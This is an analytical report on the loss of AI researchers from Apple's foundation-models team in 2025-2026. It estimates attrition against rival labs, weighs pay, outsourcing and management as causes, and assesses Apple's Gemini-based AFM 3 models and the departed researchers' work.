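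Weak evidence suggests that the Foundation Models team was also hiring. The Information reported that it had 40 researchers in 2024, and the Financial Times reported 50 to 60 in August 2025. If both counted the same kind of people, and eight left in the meantime, Apple must have hired between 18 and 28, or two or three for each person who left. But The Information's "few dozen" could equally mean that the team still had about 40 people in 2025, in which case Apple hired only enough people to replace those it lost.

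### Other laboratories

The best figures for Apple's rivals come from Zeki Data, a British data company that shared them with Fortune in August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many research and advanced-engineering staff each laboratory hired for every one who left.

| Laboratory | Hires per departure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 12 | Second quarter of 2023 |
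| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |

Zeki compiled these figures from public information on 20,900 people at ten companies. It included research scientists, research engineers and similar technical staff, but not managers, executives or interns. It warns that it may have missed people who don't appear in public sources. Zeki has no obvious reason to favour one laboratory over another, but as a company that deals in this sort of data, it benefits when a striking result gets press coverage. Google DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

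Nolan gives no ratio for Apple. The rough estimate above of two or three hires per departure for the Foundation Models team in early 2025 would put Apple close to Meta, but it is far too uncertain to rank the two companies.

DeepMind's latest figure also needs some care because Zeki gathered its data in August, before the third quarter of 2026 had ended, and several exits within a few weeks can change a quarterly ratio considerably. That month, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found a start-up. In June, Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, had gone to Anthropic. These researchers are better known than any in Apple's table, but they left in 2026, so their departures are little evidence of whether Apple was unusual in 2025.

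A fast-growing laboratory can lose many people and still have a high ratio of hires to departures, so the ratio is not an attrition rate. However, Nolan also gives Zeki's growth figures, and combining them with the ratio gives a rough estimate of attrition.

OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year, so a staff of 100 would grow to 197. OpenAI made 5.7 hires for every departure, a net gain of 4.7 people, so adding 97 people implies about 21 departures. That is 14% of the average headcount over the year, which would be about 149. Anthropic's staff grew by 152% a year, and the same calculation gives about seven departures from an average headcount of 176, or 4%.

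DeepMind's growth of 27% a year and ratio of 2 give an attrition rate of 24%. This is probably too high, because the 27% seems to be an average that includes years when DeepMind was hiring much faster relative to its losses. The estimate for OpenAI has a similar weakness. If its growth slowed to 50% in 2025, its attrition rate would be about 9%. Nolan gives no growth rate for Meta, so we can't estimate its attrition rate this way.

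Apple's loss rate was 14% if the Foundation Models team had 100 people and 28% if it had 50. Both figures are well above the estimate for Anthropic. The lower figure is about the same as the estimate for OpenAI, and the higher one is about double that estimate. DeepMind's rate in 2026 could be anywhere from well below Apple's to about the same.

These comparisons are probably a little unfair to Apple, because they set a single team, which drew attention because people were leaving it, against the whole research staff of other companies. Some groups within those companies must have lost people faster than the average. Zeki found, for example, that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had left, or 45% over about five years. The comparisons are also biased in Apple's favor, because its count includes only the departures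 reporters heard about, while Zeki could find unpublicized ones from public information.

Zeki's figures also show how easily a loss can be overstated when hires are ignored. DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left. Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined, which Nolan reports as a "net loss". But for every 100 departures, DeepMind lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31, so their number rose. Nobody has published the figures needed for the same check on Apple.

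Meta, which took half of the people in Apple's table, had the lowest ratio of the three laboratories with data for 2025. Even very high pay did not always keep its recruits for long. Andrew Tulloch, one of the most expensive, left in September 2026 after about eleven months. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing one unnamed person, that he was among the best-paid employees in the industry and had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant. Albergotti could not establish why he left.

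AppleInsider's claim that Apple's churn was about average for Silicon Valley is therefore hard to reject, but it holds only if the larger estimate of the team's size is right and few exits went unreported. If the core team had 50 to 60 people, Apple was probably losing its model builders faster than OpenAI was losing its research staff, and several times faster than Anthropic was.

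## Why researchers left: pay, outsourcing and management

AI researchers had several possible reasons to leave Apple. Rivals paid far more, Apple was considering replacing their models with another company's, and some of them disliked how Apple ran its AI work. None of the five people who left around January 2026 appears to have given a reason in public. The evidence about motives comes mostly from unnamed employees talking about the summer of 2025. The other evidence is when people left and where they went.

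### Pay

Ruoming Pang's case is the best documented. According to Business Today, he spent about 15 years at Google, where he co-founded Zanzibar, the system that controls who can access what across Google's products. Apple hired him in 2021 and let him work from New York instead of moving to California. He recruited much of the Foundation Models team and led it until July 2025, when he left for Meta Superintelligence Labs.

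Gurman first reported that Meta had offered tens of millions of dollars a year. Within days, Bloomberg reported a total of more than $200 million over several years. 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M* quotes that total and describes how Meta builds such packages. The annual and total figures are consistent, since $200 million over four or five years is $40 million to $50 million a year.

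These packages consist of a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares making up the largest part. Meta hands over the shares in instalments, and someone who leaves early loses any shares not yet handed over. AppleInsider's *Meta lured AI exec away from Apple with blockbuster $200M pay package* reports that the instalments ran for longer than the usual four years and that some payouts depended on targets, such as a set rise in Meta's share price within a year. The headline figure is therefore what a recruit could earn by staying for the whole period and meeting the targets.

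Suppose a $200 million package has $20 million in cash and $180 million in shares that vest in equal quarterly instalments over five years. Each instalment is worth $9 million if the share price stays the same. Someone who leaves after seven months has received two instalments, or $18 million, and gives up the other $162 million. Many companies vest no shares in the first year, in which case this person would lose the full $180 million. Nobody has published the actual split or vesting schedule of Pang's package.

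Pang left Meta after about seven months. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing an OpenAI spokesperson, that OpenAI had hired him, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. OpenAI had pursued him for months. Before leaving, Pang had told colleagues that he was happy at Meta and that its infrastructure, which he oversaw, was in good shape, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* (2026). He may not have told them everything he thought, but these remarks give no sign that he was unhappy there.

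Business Today rightly concluded that even very large pay packages don't guarantee that people stay, but that doesn't mean Pang was indifferent to money. Unvested shares only keep someone from leaving if the next employer won't pay for them, and in this market employers did. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes how Meta itself offered recruits compensation for the equity they gave up elsewhere. OpenAI may have done the same for Pang, but it hasn't disclosed its terms, so it is unclear whether he moved for the money or for the work.

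Apple didn't try to match Meta's offer to Pang, and if it had, it could still have lost him to the next bidder. Losing him early wouldn't have cost Apple the full $200 million, since it would have kept his unvested shares. The bigger problem was probably everyone else's pay. The offer exceeded what Apple paid Cook, its chief executive, so matching it would have given many other employees grounds to ask for a raise.

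Pang's package was not typical. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that Altman was "just being dishonest" in suggesting that Meta did this for everyone. Both men had an interest in how the offers looked. For the rest of Pang's team, a more useful guide is Bloomberg's report, cited by 9to5Mac, that some members had received approaches worth $10 million to $40 million a year.

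These were offers, and nobody has reported what the people who accepted received. MacRumors' *Apple Continues Losing AI Experts to Meta* (2025) presumes that the engineers who followed Pang to Meta also had offers Apple was unwilling to match, which is likely but not established. There are no pay figures for any of the January departures.

### Outsourcing

On 30 June 2025 Bloomberg reported that Apple was considering models from OpenAI or Anthropic for the new Siri. Apple had asked both companies to train versions of their models that could run on its own cloud servers for testing, according to the version of the report in The Japan Times. Apple was still developing a Siri based on its own models, so the Foundation Models team was in effect competing with outside suppliers for its main job.

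Some team members felt that Apple was making them scapegoats for its slow progress in generative AI, according to Gurman's reporting, cited in 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp* (2025). A week later, in his article on Pang's exit, Gurman wrote that the discussions had "soured some of the morale" in the preceding weeks.

AppleInsider's *Apple's AI team grew fast, but it probably won't shrink as quickly*, which summarises a report by The Information, helps explain why they felt this way. Early in 2025 the team believed that a Siri built on its large language model could be ready by April. It showed Giannandrea a version that could hold a conversation and complete tasks, and according to one source he was calling it the "future of the company" by the end of the meeting. In March, Apple delayed the new Siri to 2026 without consulting Pang's team or explaining what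 was wrong. When Apple took Siri away from Giannandrea, it assured the team that the problem was Siri and not the models, but the Siri group then began to look at other companies' models.

A researcher could reasonably object to Apple buying a model from another company, even if their own salary and job title stayed the same. Training a large model takes months, and much of the reward is seeing people use it. If Apple uses the purchased model instead, the researcher's work may never be released, leaving them with less to show future employers. The team would also find it harder to argue for the next expensive training run. Some of its work would continue, because Apple would still need small models for its devices and people to adapt whatever it bought. But adapting another company's model is a different job from designing one, and people who joined Apple to do pretraining might not want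 it.

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google (2026) announced that the next generation of Apple's foundation models would be based on Gemini. Gurman's article on the January departures came out less than three weeks later. According to the summary in Wallstreetcn's *Core AI talent continues to flow out* (2026), a significant portion of the dozen or more researchers Apple lost over the previous six months left because it had decided to outsource some of its technology. PYMNTS's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers to Meta and Google*, describing the same article, reports only that the decision "hasn't sat well with staff".

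This is the most direct evidence that outsourcing drove people away, but it is thin, with no names or number of people who left for this reason. AppleInsider fairly pointed out in July 2025 that employees who talk to journalists may have a grievance, while contented colleagues have little reason to talk. The unhappiness was probably real, since two news organisations described it separately, but it is harder to know how widely the team shared it or how many people resigned because of it.

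### Management and working conditions

Some of the complaints predated the talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Information, Giannandrea showed little urgency in responding to ChatGPT and held back Pang's work on large language models. Even after Apple Intelligence launched in 2024, the team felt that senior management had given it no clear direction. After March 2025, its boss no longer controlled the main product its models were meant for. Giannandrea's exit in December, which Fortune's *Apple AI chief John Giannandrea heads for the exits* (2025) described as coming "at long last", brought another change of command. The four researchers were gone within about two months.

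The most detailed complaints are in KrASIA's *Trapped by silence*, a translation of an article by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr. Its unnamed sources blame Federighi for a rule against publishing AI research unless the work ships in a product. They also say the team trained models with hundreds of billions of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), close in ability to those of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The team then had to shrink the models to run on Apple's own chips, which were slower than the Nvidia H100 processors then common in the industry. Pang asked Federighi's division for permission to publish the results, and it refused.

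The article wrongly gives the $200 million as an annual figure. It also dates Pang's appeal to 12 July, "just before his departure", although Gurman had reported the departure on 7 July. Pang may still have been on the payroll on 12 July, but a refusal that came after he had decided to leave can't have caused him to leave.

The rule on publishing can't have been as strict as the article suggests either. Wang's page lists a June 2025 preprint on making models more efficient, and three releases or announcements of work that year in all, two of them of code. Apple also published a long technical report on its models that summer, and according to The Information, it was allowing papers more often than it used to. Apple probably let researchers publish techniques but kept quiet about its largest unreleased models. That would have frustrated Pang, whose main achievement was one of those models,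 more than a researcher with a new algorithm.

The evidence that researchers left over a lack of computing power is even weaker. KrASIA's sources complained about the hardware that finished models had to run on, which is a separate problem from having too few processors to train them. The article also cites Gurman's reporting that Federighi was sceptical of AI and reluctant to approve large investments, and it describes Apple's AI budget as small next to OpenAI's. A small budget would presumably leave a team with less computing power for training, but no researcher is on record as leaving Apple for that reason.

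### What the dates and destinations fit

The dates don't rule out outsourcing as a reason for Tom Gunter's departure, although he, Mario Srouji and Liutong Zhou all left before Bloomberg reported the talks. Employees usually know about such talks before reporters do, and Gunter, as Pang's deputy, would have been among the first to hear. According to The Information, the Siri group looked at outside models some time after the March reorganisation, while KrASIA's sources say the idea was first discussed in early 2025.

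The work these employees did suggests that they left for reasons beyond the dispute over models, most likely offers from rich competitors. Srouji and Jian Zhang, the two robotics researchers, had little to lose from Apple buying a language model. According to PYMNTS, The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that dozens of employees had left Apple for OpenAI and Meta, including specialists in audio, watch design and robotics. A watch designer is unlikely to have resigned over Siri's choice of model.

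The timing of the losses to Meta is also consistent with pay as a reason for leaving. Meta began its hiring spree around the start of that summer, and members of Apple's Foundation Models team began leaving for it in July. Laboratories with no plans to outsource were also losing people to Meta.

Reported exits of researchers stopped after January 2026, even though the agreement with Google went ahead. This is modest evidence against outsourcing as the main cause, because exits would probably have continued for a while if the agreement had been driving people out. However, the people who minded most may already have left, and some later exits may have gone unreported.

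Outsourcing better explains why the models team in particular was open to offers, since it takes less money to hire away researchers who expect to be sidelined. Outsourcing is also hard to separate from the complaints about management, because managers decided both to drop the team's models and not to tell the team why Siri was late.

Each of the January departures fits a somewhat different explanation.

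**Haoxuan You**'s departure fits the pay explanation best, because You joined Meta's superintelligence group, which offered the packages described above. Pang was working there at the time, and Yang, You's former internship mentor, was also leaving Apple. Either of them could have influenced the decision.

Outsourcing is a more plausible explanation for **Bailin Wang**'s departure than for the others. Wang worked on pretraining, which Apple most obviously no longer needed to do itself if it was going to start from Gemini. The move to recommendations at Meta doesn't look like a search for a more ambitious AI laboratory, and the reports of enormous pay packages concern a different part of Meta. But Wang may simply have found the job interesting, since Wang's research was about handling long inputs efficiently and software that recommends posts often has to process a long history of what a user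 has looked at.

Zirui Wang's move to Google DeepMind may simply continue a pattern of frequent job changes. According to KrASIA, he joined Google in 2020, moved to Apple, left in 2024 for xAI to lead the later stages of training for its Grok 3 model, and then returned to Apple. If that is right, January's move was his fourth change of employer since 2020 and took him back to a former one. His first departure from Apple also came before any of the events of 2025. Outsourcing could also help explain the move, because Google was supplying Apple's models, and someone who wanted to build the models behind Siri could by then do so more directly at Google DeepMind than at Apple.

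Stuart Bowers's reasons for leaving are the least clear. The reports of low morale concern the Foundation Models team, but Bowers was a manager on Siri and had good reason to welcome a better model from outside. Apple had given Bowers a bigger job the previous spring, so it wasn't pushing Bowers aside at that point. Google may have offered more money or more interesting work, but nobody has reported the terms.

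None of the three explanations fits **Yinfei Yang** very well. High pay elsewhere is an unlikely motive because a founder gives up a reliable salary for shares that may become worthless, though they could be worth a great deal if the start-up succeeds. Yang lists his time at Apple as 2022 to 2025 on his own page, so he had probably left before Apple and Google announced their agreement, although he could have known it was coming. He gives no reason there for leaving, but he describes his current focus as visual intelligence and reasoning, which is what his start-up, Elorian, works on. He had already spent years on models that combine images and text, so he most likely left because he wanted to build a particular kind of model and preferred to do it in his own company.

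Two of the five moves, You's and Bailin Wang's, fit one of the usual explanations reasonably well. But the evidence for this is only a job description and a destination, and one candid interview could disprove it.

### How Apple tried to keep people

Apple did respond to the offers from rivals, but the measures that reporters have described mostly went to other groups.

| When | Measure | For whom | Reported amount |
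|---|---|---|---|
| Around June 2025 | Counteroffers | The MLX team | None |
| July 2025 | Pay rises | Foundation Models team | "Marginal" |
| Around the start of August 2025 | A meeting with staff and a pledge to invest more in AI | The company | None |
| March 2026 | Special stock bonuses | iPhone product designers | Up to $400,000 |
| 2026 | An apparent deal to stay until the new Siri shipped | Mike Rockwell, head of Siri | None |

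MLX is Apple's open-source software for training and running AI models on its own chips. The whole team behind it threatened to quit, and Apple used counteroffers to persuade its members to stay, according to AppleInsider's *Apple faces AI talent turmoil as senior Siri researcher departs*. This is some of the best evidence that pay mattered and that Apple could compete when it tried. The MLX team may also have been easier to keep than the Foundation Models team, because its engineers could already show their work publicly and buying a language model from Google would not make their software redundant.

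The Foundation Models team received small raises, but its pay remained well below what Meta was offering. Cook held a meeting with staff, which the Financial Times called rare, about Apple's need to "win" in AI. A former Apple executive told the newspaper that Cook was doing this because "the narrative has gotten away from him". More investment might have given researchers more processors and bigger projects, but the newspaper reported no promise about their pay or whether Apple would use their models.

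TechRepublic's *Apple Offers Up to $400K to Keep iPhone Designers* (2026) explains that Apple's March 2026 bonuses went to the people who design the iPhone's hardware, whom OpenAI and other companies were trying to hire for new devices. The bonuses were not a response to the January departures, and they would have done little to keep the models team. The largest was $400,000, or 4% of the $10 million at the low end of the yearly offers that some of the team's members had received.

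The arrangement with Rockwell was also meant to get a product finished. 9to5Mac inferred that arrangement from a report that he was unlikely to leave before the Siri upgrade. Apple may have privately looked for a similar way to keep its best model researchers, but its strongest publicly known efforts to keep staff were in chips, hardware design, MLX and Siri. It might have judged that paying a model researcher $10 million or more a year made little sense when it was about to get its largest models from Google.

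## Whether Apple needs its own models when it can use Google's

Whether that would have been a sound judgement depends on what the departing researchers could do and how much of it Google could supply. All four who left in January contributed to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, so they had worked on the models Apple was shipping when it made its agreement with Google. Their own papers show more precisely what they were good at.

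### What the four researchers had built

Haoxuan You did the earliest of this work at Apple, as an intern. *Ferret* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described a multimodal model that can discuss a particular part of a picture. Zirui Wang and Yinfei Yang were co-authors. A user might circle an object and ask what it is, or ask where in a photographed room to have dinner and get the position of the table. Earlier systems mostly learned to interpret marked areas and to locate objects separately, and users could mark things only with a point or a rectangle. A rectangle can be ambiguous because two objects of quite different shapes may fit into almost the same one.

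Ferret represents a marked region both as coordinates, written as ordinary numbers on a scale of 1,000 steps, and as a summary of what the region looks like. To make the summary, the model samples 512 points inside the outline, whatever its shape, and merges neighbouring points in two rounds until 32 remain. When the model answers, it puts an object's coordinates straight after the word for that object.

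Haoxuan You and colleagues trained Ferret on about 1.1 million examples, including 95,000 meant to stop it from describing objects that aren't in the image. It beat the best existing multimodal model by an average of 20.4% at describing and reasoning about regions of an image, though on a test the team had designed. A successor, *Ferret-v2* (2024), did better by using higher-resolution images. Apple could use the method in any feature that lets people point at something on the screen or in a photo and ask about it.

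Ferret's language model was Vicuna, an adaptation of Meta's LLaMA, and the component that turned pictures into numbers came from OpenAI. So in 2023 these researchers were already taking a model from elsewhere and adding an ability it lacked, which is roughly what the Google agreement would later require.

*MM1* (McKinzie, Gan and colleagues, 2024) is a study of how to train a multimodal model. Zirui Wang was a co-author and Yang was one of two senior authors. The researchers changed one ingredient of a small model at a time and measured the effect. They then used the best combination to train models with up to 30 billion parameters, and larger models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

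Raising the image resolution from 224 to 336 pixels a side helped most, improving scores by about 3%. Doubling the size of the component that reads the image usually added less than 1%. The design of the connection between that component and the language model hardly mattered, although earlier work had suggested it did.

Training on captioned pictures helped the model answer questions without examples in the prompt. Training on documents that mix pictures and text helped it learn from a few examples in the prompt. Without those documents, its score with eight examples fell from above 61% to 45%. A ratio of five parts captioned pictures and five parts mixed documents to one part plain text worked well.

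Knowledge like this is hard to buy. *MM1* notes that most developers publish almost nothing about how they arrived at their designs, even when they release the model itself. A company also loses this knowledge when its researchers leave, and nine of the 32 people who wrote *MM1* are in the table of departures above.

Apple applied such lessons to the models described in its 2025 report. It trained them on the same three kinds of data, but in very different proportions. In the stage that taught them to understand pictures, 60% of the data was plain text. Apple evidently had to work out the mixture again for a new model. The report also describes an in-house model that locates the things named in a caption and adds their coordinates after the words, as Ferret does in its answers. This model probably grew out of the Ferret work, but Apple doesn't name it. Visual Intelligence, which can turn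 a photo of a flyer into a calendar event, depends on this kind of training.

### Bailin Wang and cheaper attention

Bailin Wang worked on attention, the step by which a model relates each token in a text to the ones before it. For every token the model computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each of them a list of numbers. The output for token $t$ is an average of all the values so far, weighted towards the tokens whose keys best match the query:

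$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} e^{q_t \cdot k_i}\, v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} e^{q_t \cdot k_i}}$$

The model has to keep every earlier key and value in memory, so a long text takes up a lot of it. A common remedy is a sliding window, in which the model looks back only at the most recent tokens and ignores the rest. Another is linear attention, which folds each token into a running summary $S$ of fixed size:

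$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)^\top v_t$$

Here $\phi$ is a function that transforms the key. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (2023), which Bailin Wang co-wrote, adds a way for old information to fade from the summary. The summary never grows, but it loses detail, and models that rely on it alone are worse at recalling specific facts from a text.

*RATTENTION* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, combined the two remedies. A window of $w$ tokens handles recent text exactly, and the summary covers only text older than the window, so for token $t$ the model uses $S_{t-w-1}$. Ruoming Pang was one of the paper's four authors.

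The memory saving comes from being able to use a much smaller window. In the models tested, three out of every four layers used a window and the fourth covered the whole text. For a text of 4,096 tokens, shrinking the window from 4,096 tokens to 1,024 cuts the memory for those three layers by three quarters and the total across all layers by 56%. A window of 512 would cut the total by roughly 65%.

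Wang and colleagues concluded that a 512-token window with the summary reliably matches full attention. Their results for a model with three billion parameters mostly support this. On school maths problems, the model scored 33.7% with the summary, 34.2% with full attention and 28.0% with a plain window of the same size. On a broad test of knowledge, however, it scored 55.6% with the summary, about a point below full attention and almost the same as with the plain window.

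Apple's 2025 server model had the same arrangement of layers, with a window of 4,096 tokens, so this method could have replaced its windows fairly directly. It would suit features that process long documents or email threads. Apple hasn't said whether it adopted the method.

### Apple's models before the agreement

The 2025 report describes a model with about three billion parameters for phones, tablets and computers, and a larger one for Apple's servers. To fit the smaller model onto a phone, Apple stored most of its parameters in two bits each instead of 16, which shrinks the model to around 0.8 gigabytes. This lowered its score on the broad knowledge test from 67.8% to 64.4%.

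Before compression, the small model scored slightly higher on that test than a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, and clearly higher than a somewhat larger one from Google. Alibaba's newer model, also somewhat larger, beat it by seven points. The server model did worse against its competitors, scoring 80.2%, while Meta's LLaMA 4 Scout, a model of comparable size, scored 84.9% and OpenAI's GPT-4o, then over a year old, scored 85.7%. Human graders rated the server model more favorably against Scout than the test did, but they also preferred GPT-4o.

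By mid-2025, Apple's team was competitive at small models but behind at large ones. It already relied partly on Google, because it had trained the server model on 8,192 Google AI chips rented through Google's cloud.

### What Google agreed to supply

The joint statement that Google published on 12 January 2026 describes a multi-year collaboration covering both Gemini and Google's cloud technology. The resulting models would power a more personal Siri and other features, and would still run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute.

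The companies gave no price or technical details. The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* cites earlier reports that Apple could pay around $1 billion a year. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the Gemini model intended for Siri had 1.2 trillion parameters, eight times as many as Apple's own cloud model. Neither company has confirmed these figures.

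On the call with analysts on 29 January, Tim Cook said Apple chose Google's technology because it was the "most capable" foundation, according to the transcript published by Snell and MacRumors' *Apple Explains How Gemini-Powered Siri Will Work* (2026). The joint statement uses the same phrase, so Apple's stated reason was quality. Some reports instead quote Cook as saying "most efficient", which would suggest that Apple chose it to save money. Cook declined to say more about the terms, and Fortune (2026) complained of "canned nonanswers" about Apple's AI plans.

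At that time Apple still used its own models on its devices, while the two planned versions of Siri would use models developed by Google's team, according to Wallstreetcn. That division had ended by 8 June 2026, when Apple presented its third generation of foundation models, AFM 3, and described all five models as custom-built in collaboration with Google.

| Model | Parameters | Where it runs | What it is for |
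|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | On the device | Everyday text and image understanding |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active | On the most capable devices | Expressive voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Not published | Servers with Apple's chips | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Not published | Servers with Apple's chips | Creating and editing images |
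| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Not published | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning, tasks that use other software |

Commentators disagreed about whose models these were. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) says that the new Siri runs on a custom Gemini model. Federighi said, "The amount of Google Assistant we use is none" (quoted in MacDailyNews, *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, 2026). AppleInsider went further, writing that "you never touch a drop of Google code".

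Much of this disagreement is about distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple distilled all five models from unspecified Gemini models. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* similarly describes the cloud models as Apple's own, later refined with data from Google's best models. A distilled model can be separate software and still get much of its ability from the teacher.

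AppleInsider's claim may well be true of the finished software. But Apple has also written that all the models "shared a common initial foundation" before they were specialised, without saying whether that foundation was Apple's own work or part of Gemini.

### What Apple gained by using Google's technology

Quality is the best argument for the agreement. Apple's graders preferred the new server model's answers on 64.7% of text prompts and the 2025 model's on 8.7%, with the rest presumably ties. The figures for the small on-device model were 45.6% and 23.3%. The server model, where Apple had been weaker, improved more, as one would expect if Google's help was most useful for large models.

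These comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from Google, since Apple's own researchers also had another year to work on the models. Apple published no comparison with Gemini or ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much of the gap with the leaders it closed.

The agreement also produced results quickly. Apple had a new family of models to show less than five months after announcing the agreement, though the companies must have started work earlier. Apple had already missed one date for the new Siri with its in-house effort, and it would probably have missed another if it had rebuilt the team first.

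The reported price of $1 billion a year looks low for a company of Apple's size. It comes to $250 million a quarter, or about 1.4% of Apple's $18.4 billion in operating expenses in the last quarter of 2025. Keeping the team could have cost as much. Rivals had reportedly offered some of its members $10 million to $40 million a year, and at those rates 50 researchers would cost $500 million to $2 billion a year, excluding computing. Apple wouldn't have had to match every offer, but it would still have had to pay people to adapt Google's models, so using those models wouldn't have saved the whole cost of the team.

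Falling prices are a further reason to buy. If a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, a company that waits can buy it for less, while a company that trains its own may soon find a competitor selling a better one for a fraction of the cost. But the same trend also makes models cheaper to build. In 2025 Apple changed how it trained the large teacher model for its on-device model and cut the cost of that step by 90%. Falling prices are therefore a reason not to rush into expensive training runs, but a much weaker reason to give up the ability to do them.

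### The risks of depending on Google

Google is an awkward supplier because it makes Android, its own phones, and an assistant that competes with Siri. It could keep its best models for its own products for a while, or charge more when the contract is renewed. But an analyst on the January call pointed out that the companies already share revenue from search, and Google would presumably not want to risk that relationship over Siri.

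Distillation gives Apple some protection, since a model already on people's phones would keep working if the supplier withdrew. But the next generation would be harder to build, because Apple would have to find another teacher model or train one.

A capable in-house team would also strengthen Apple's position in negotiations with Google. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Siri built with Gemini is worth $3 billion a year to Apple, and one built on Apple's own models is worth $1 billion and costs nothing extra. Apple would then be willing to pay Google up to $2 billion a year. If Apple's researchers improved their model until that Siri was worth $2.5 billion, the most Google could charge would fall to $500 million, so the team could be worth paying for even if Apple never released the model.

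Other suppliers can do part of the same job. Apple had talked to OpenAI and Anthropic before it chose Google, and Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* says app developers can now use its software framework with Claude, Gemini or any other model that follows a common standard. Switching models is therefore easy for an app but would be harder for Siri, because Apple would have to distil its models again from a new teacher, compress them and repeat the testing.

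Privacy is a fairly weak reason for Apple to build its own models, because users' privacy depends on where a model runs and who can read the requests. A model trained by Google can run on a phone without sending Google anything. According to AppleInsider, Google has confirmed that it won't receive Apple's user data. Privacy is harder to ensure with AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs in Google's data centres. Apple says it extended Private Cloud Compute to those machines with the same guarantees, but users have to trust that the design works in a building Apple doesn't own. Apple could avoid this problem by running its most capable model on its own servers, regardless of who trained it.

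Apple also has reason to want something its competitors can't offer. Google can put Gemini's abilities into Android phones, so an assistant that is good only because of Gemini wouldn't give people a reason to buy an iPhone. For this reason, analysts cited by Wallstreetcn thought Apple was unlikely to rely on outside partners in the long run. Supporters of the platform view would reply that people pay for the integration with apps and personal data. They may be right, but building that integration also requires people who understand the models.

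### Models that have to fit a phone

Apple's expertise is hardest to replace in on-device models, and AFM 3 Core Advanced is the best example. A language model normally has to fit entirely in a device's working memory, which is fast but scarce. A writer for Viticci's site MacStories was impressed that a model with 20 billion parameters could run on phones with 12 gigabytes of working memory. If Apple stored each parameter in two bits, as it did in 2025, the whole model would take up about five gigabytes, leaving much less memory for everything else on the phone.

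Apple's solution was to keep the full model in flash storage, where a phone keeps its apps and photos, and to load into memory only the parts that a request needs. Many large models use only some of their parts, called experts, at a time, but they typically choose new ones for every token, and flash storage is too slow for that. Core Advanced chooses its experts once for the whole prompt and changes them only occasionally while it writes the answer. Some experts always stay in memory, which further reduces how much the phone has to load. At two bits per parameter, four billion active parameters would need about one gigabyte of memory.

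The idea comes from Apple's research. In *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small predictor to read the user's instruction and pick the parameters most relevant to it, so that writing code and translating a letter would use different parts of the same model. They trained the predictor and the language model together, because a language model trained only with all its parts on would perform badly when some were switched off.

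In Apple's tests of the finished product, graders preferred its dictation to the old system's by 44.7% to 17.6%, and rated its voices 4.15 out of 5, up from 3.87. In both tests the model used only one billion parameters at a time. The main drawback is that few people can use it yet. On phones it needs an iPhone 17 Pro or later, according to Krause in *Apple Foundation Modelle*.

Google also worked on this model, so it doesn't prove that Apple could have built it alone. MacStories guessed that Apple had been developing it for some time and then improved it with distillation from Gemini. This seems plausible because the research paper appeared a year before the agreement. A finished Gemini model still would not have met the need, because this design depends on how much memory an iPhone has and how quickly it reads from storage.

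Apple's devices also run many models that have little to do with chatbots. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) counted 463 machine-learning files on a single iPhone, some simple decision trees and text classifiers. Nobody has suggested Google should take these over. Apple needs machine-learning engineers for them, but mostly not the scarce kind who can pretrain a large language model.

### Which of the lost skills Apple still needed

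Pretraining, which Bailin Wang had worked on, may be harder for Apple to do without than it first seems. In its June announcement, Apple wrote that it had greatly expanded pretraining for AFM 3, again on Google's chips, and the designs of both Core Advanced and AFM 3 Cloud build on Apple's earlier work. Someone had to choose those designs before a teacher model could help train them. Apple hasn't said how its staff and Google's divided the work, so it may have needed fewer people for this than before.

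Wang's specialty, making models use less memory, is useful whoever trains them, but the particular method may matter less if Apple starts from a finished model. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) compares ways of making an existing model more efficient to run. One of Alibaba's models originally averaged 72.5% on six tests, and 71.6% with a plain sliding window and no further training. Converting it to gated linear attention, the method Wang had helped develop, lowered the average to 51.3%. The conversion involved very little retraining, and *RATTENTION* used linear attention alongside a window in models trained from the start, so this result doesn't measure the value of Wang's work at Apple. It does suggest that a company adapting someone else's model can sometimes use a simpler technique.

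Haoxuan You's skills probably lost less of their value. Gemini can already interpret pictures, but an assistant that acts on what's on the screen has to find the right button in Apple's own software, which requires suitable training data and tests. Yang's experience was broader. Apple would need experiments like those in *MM1* to decide which of Gemini's abilities to transfer to a model small enough for a phone.

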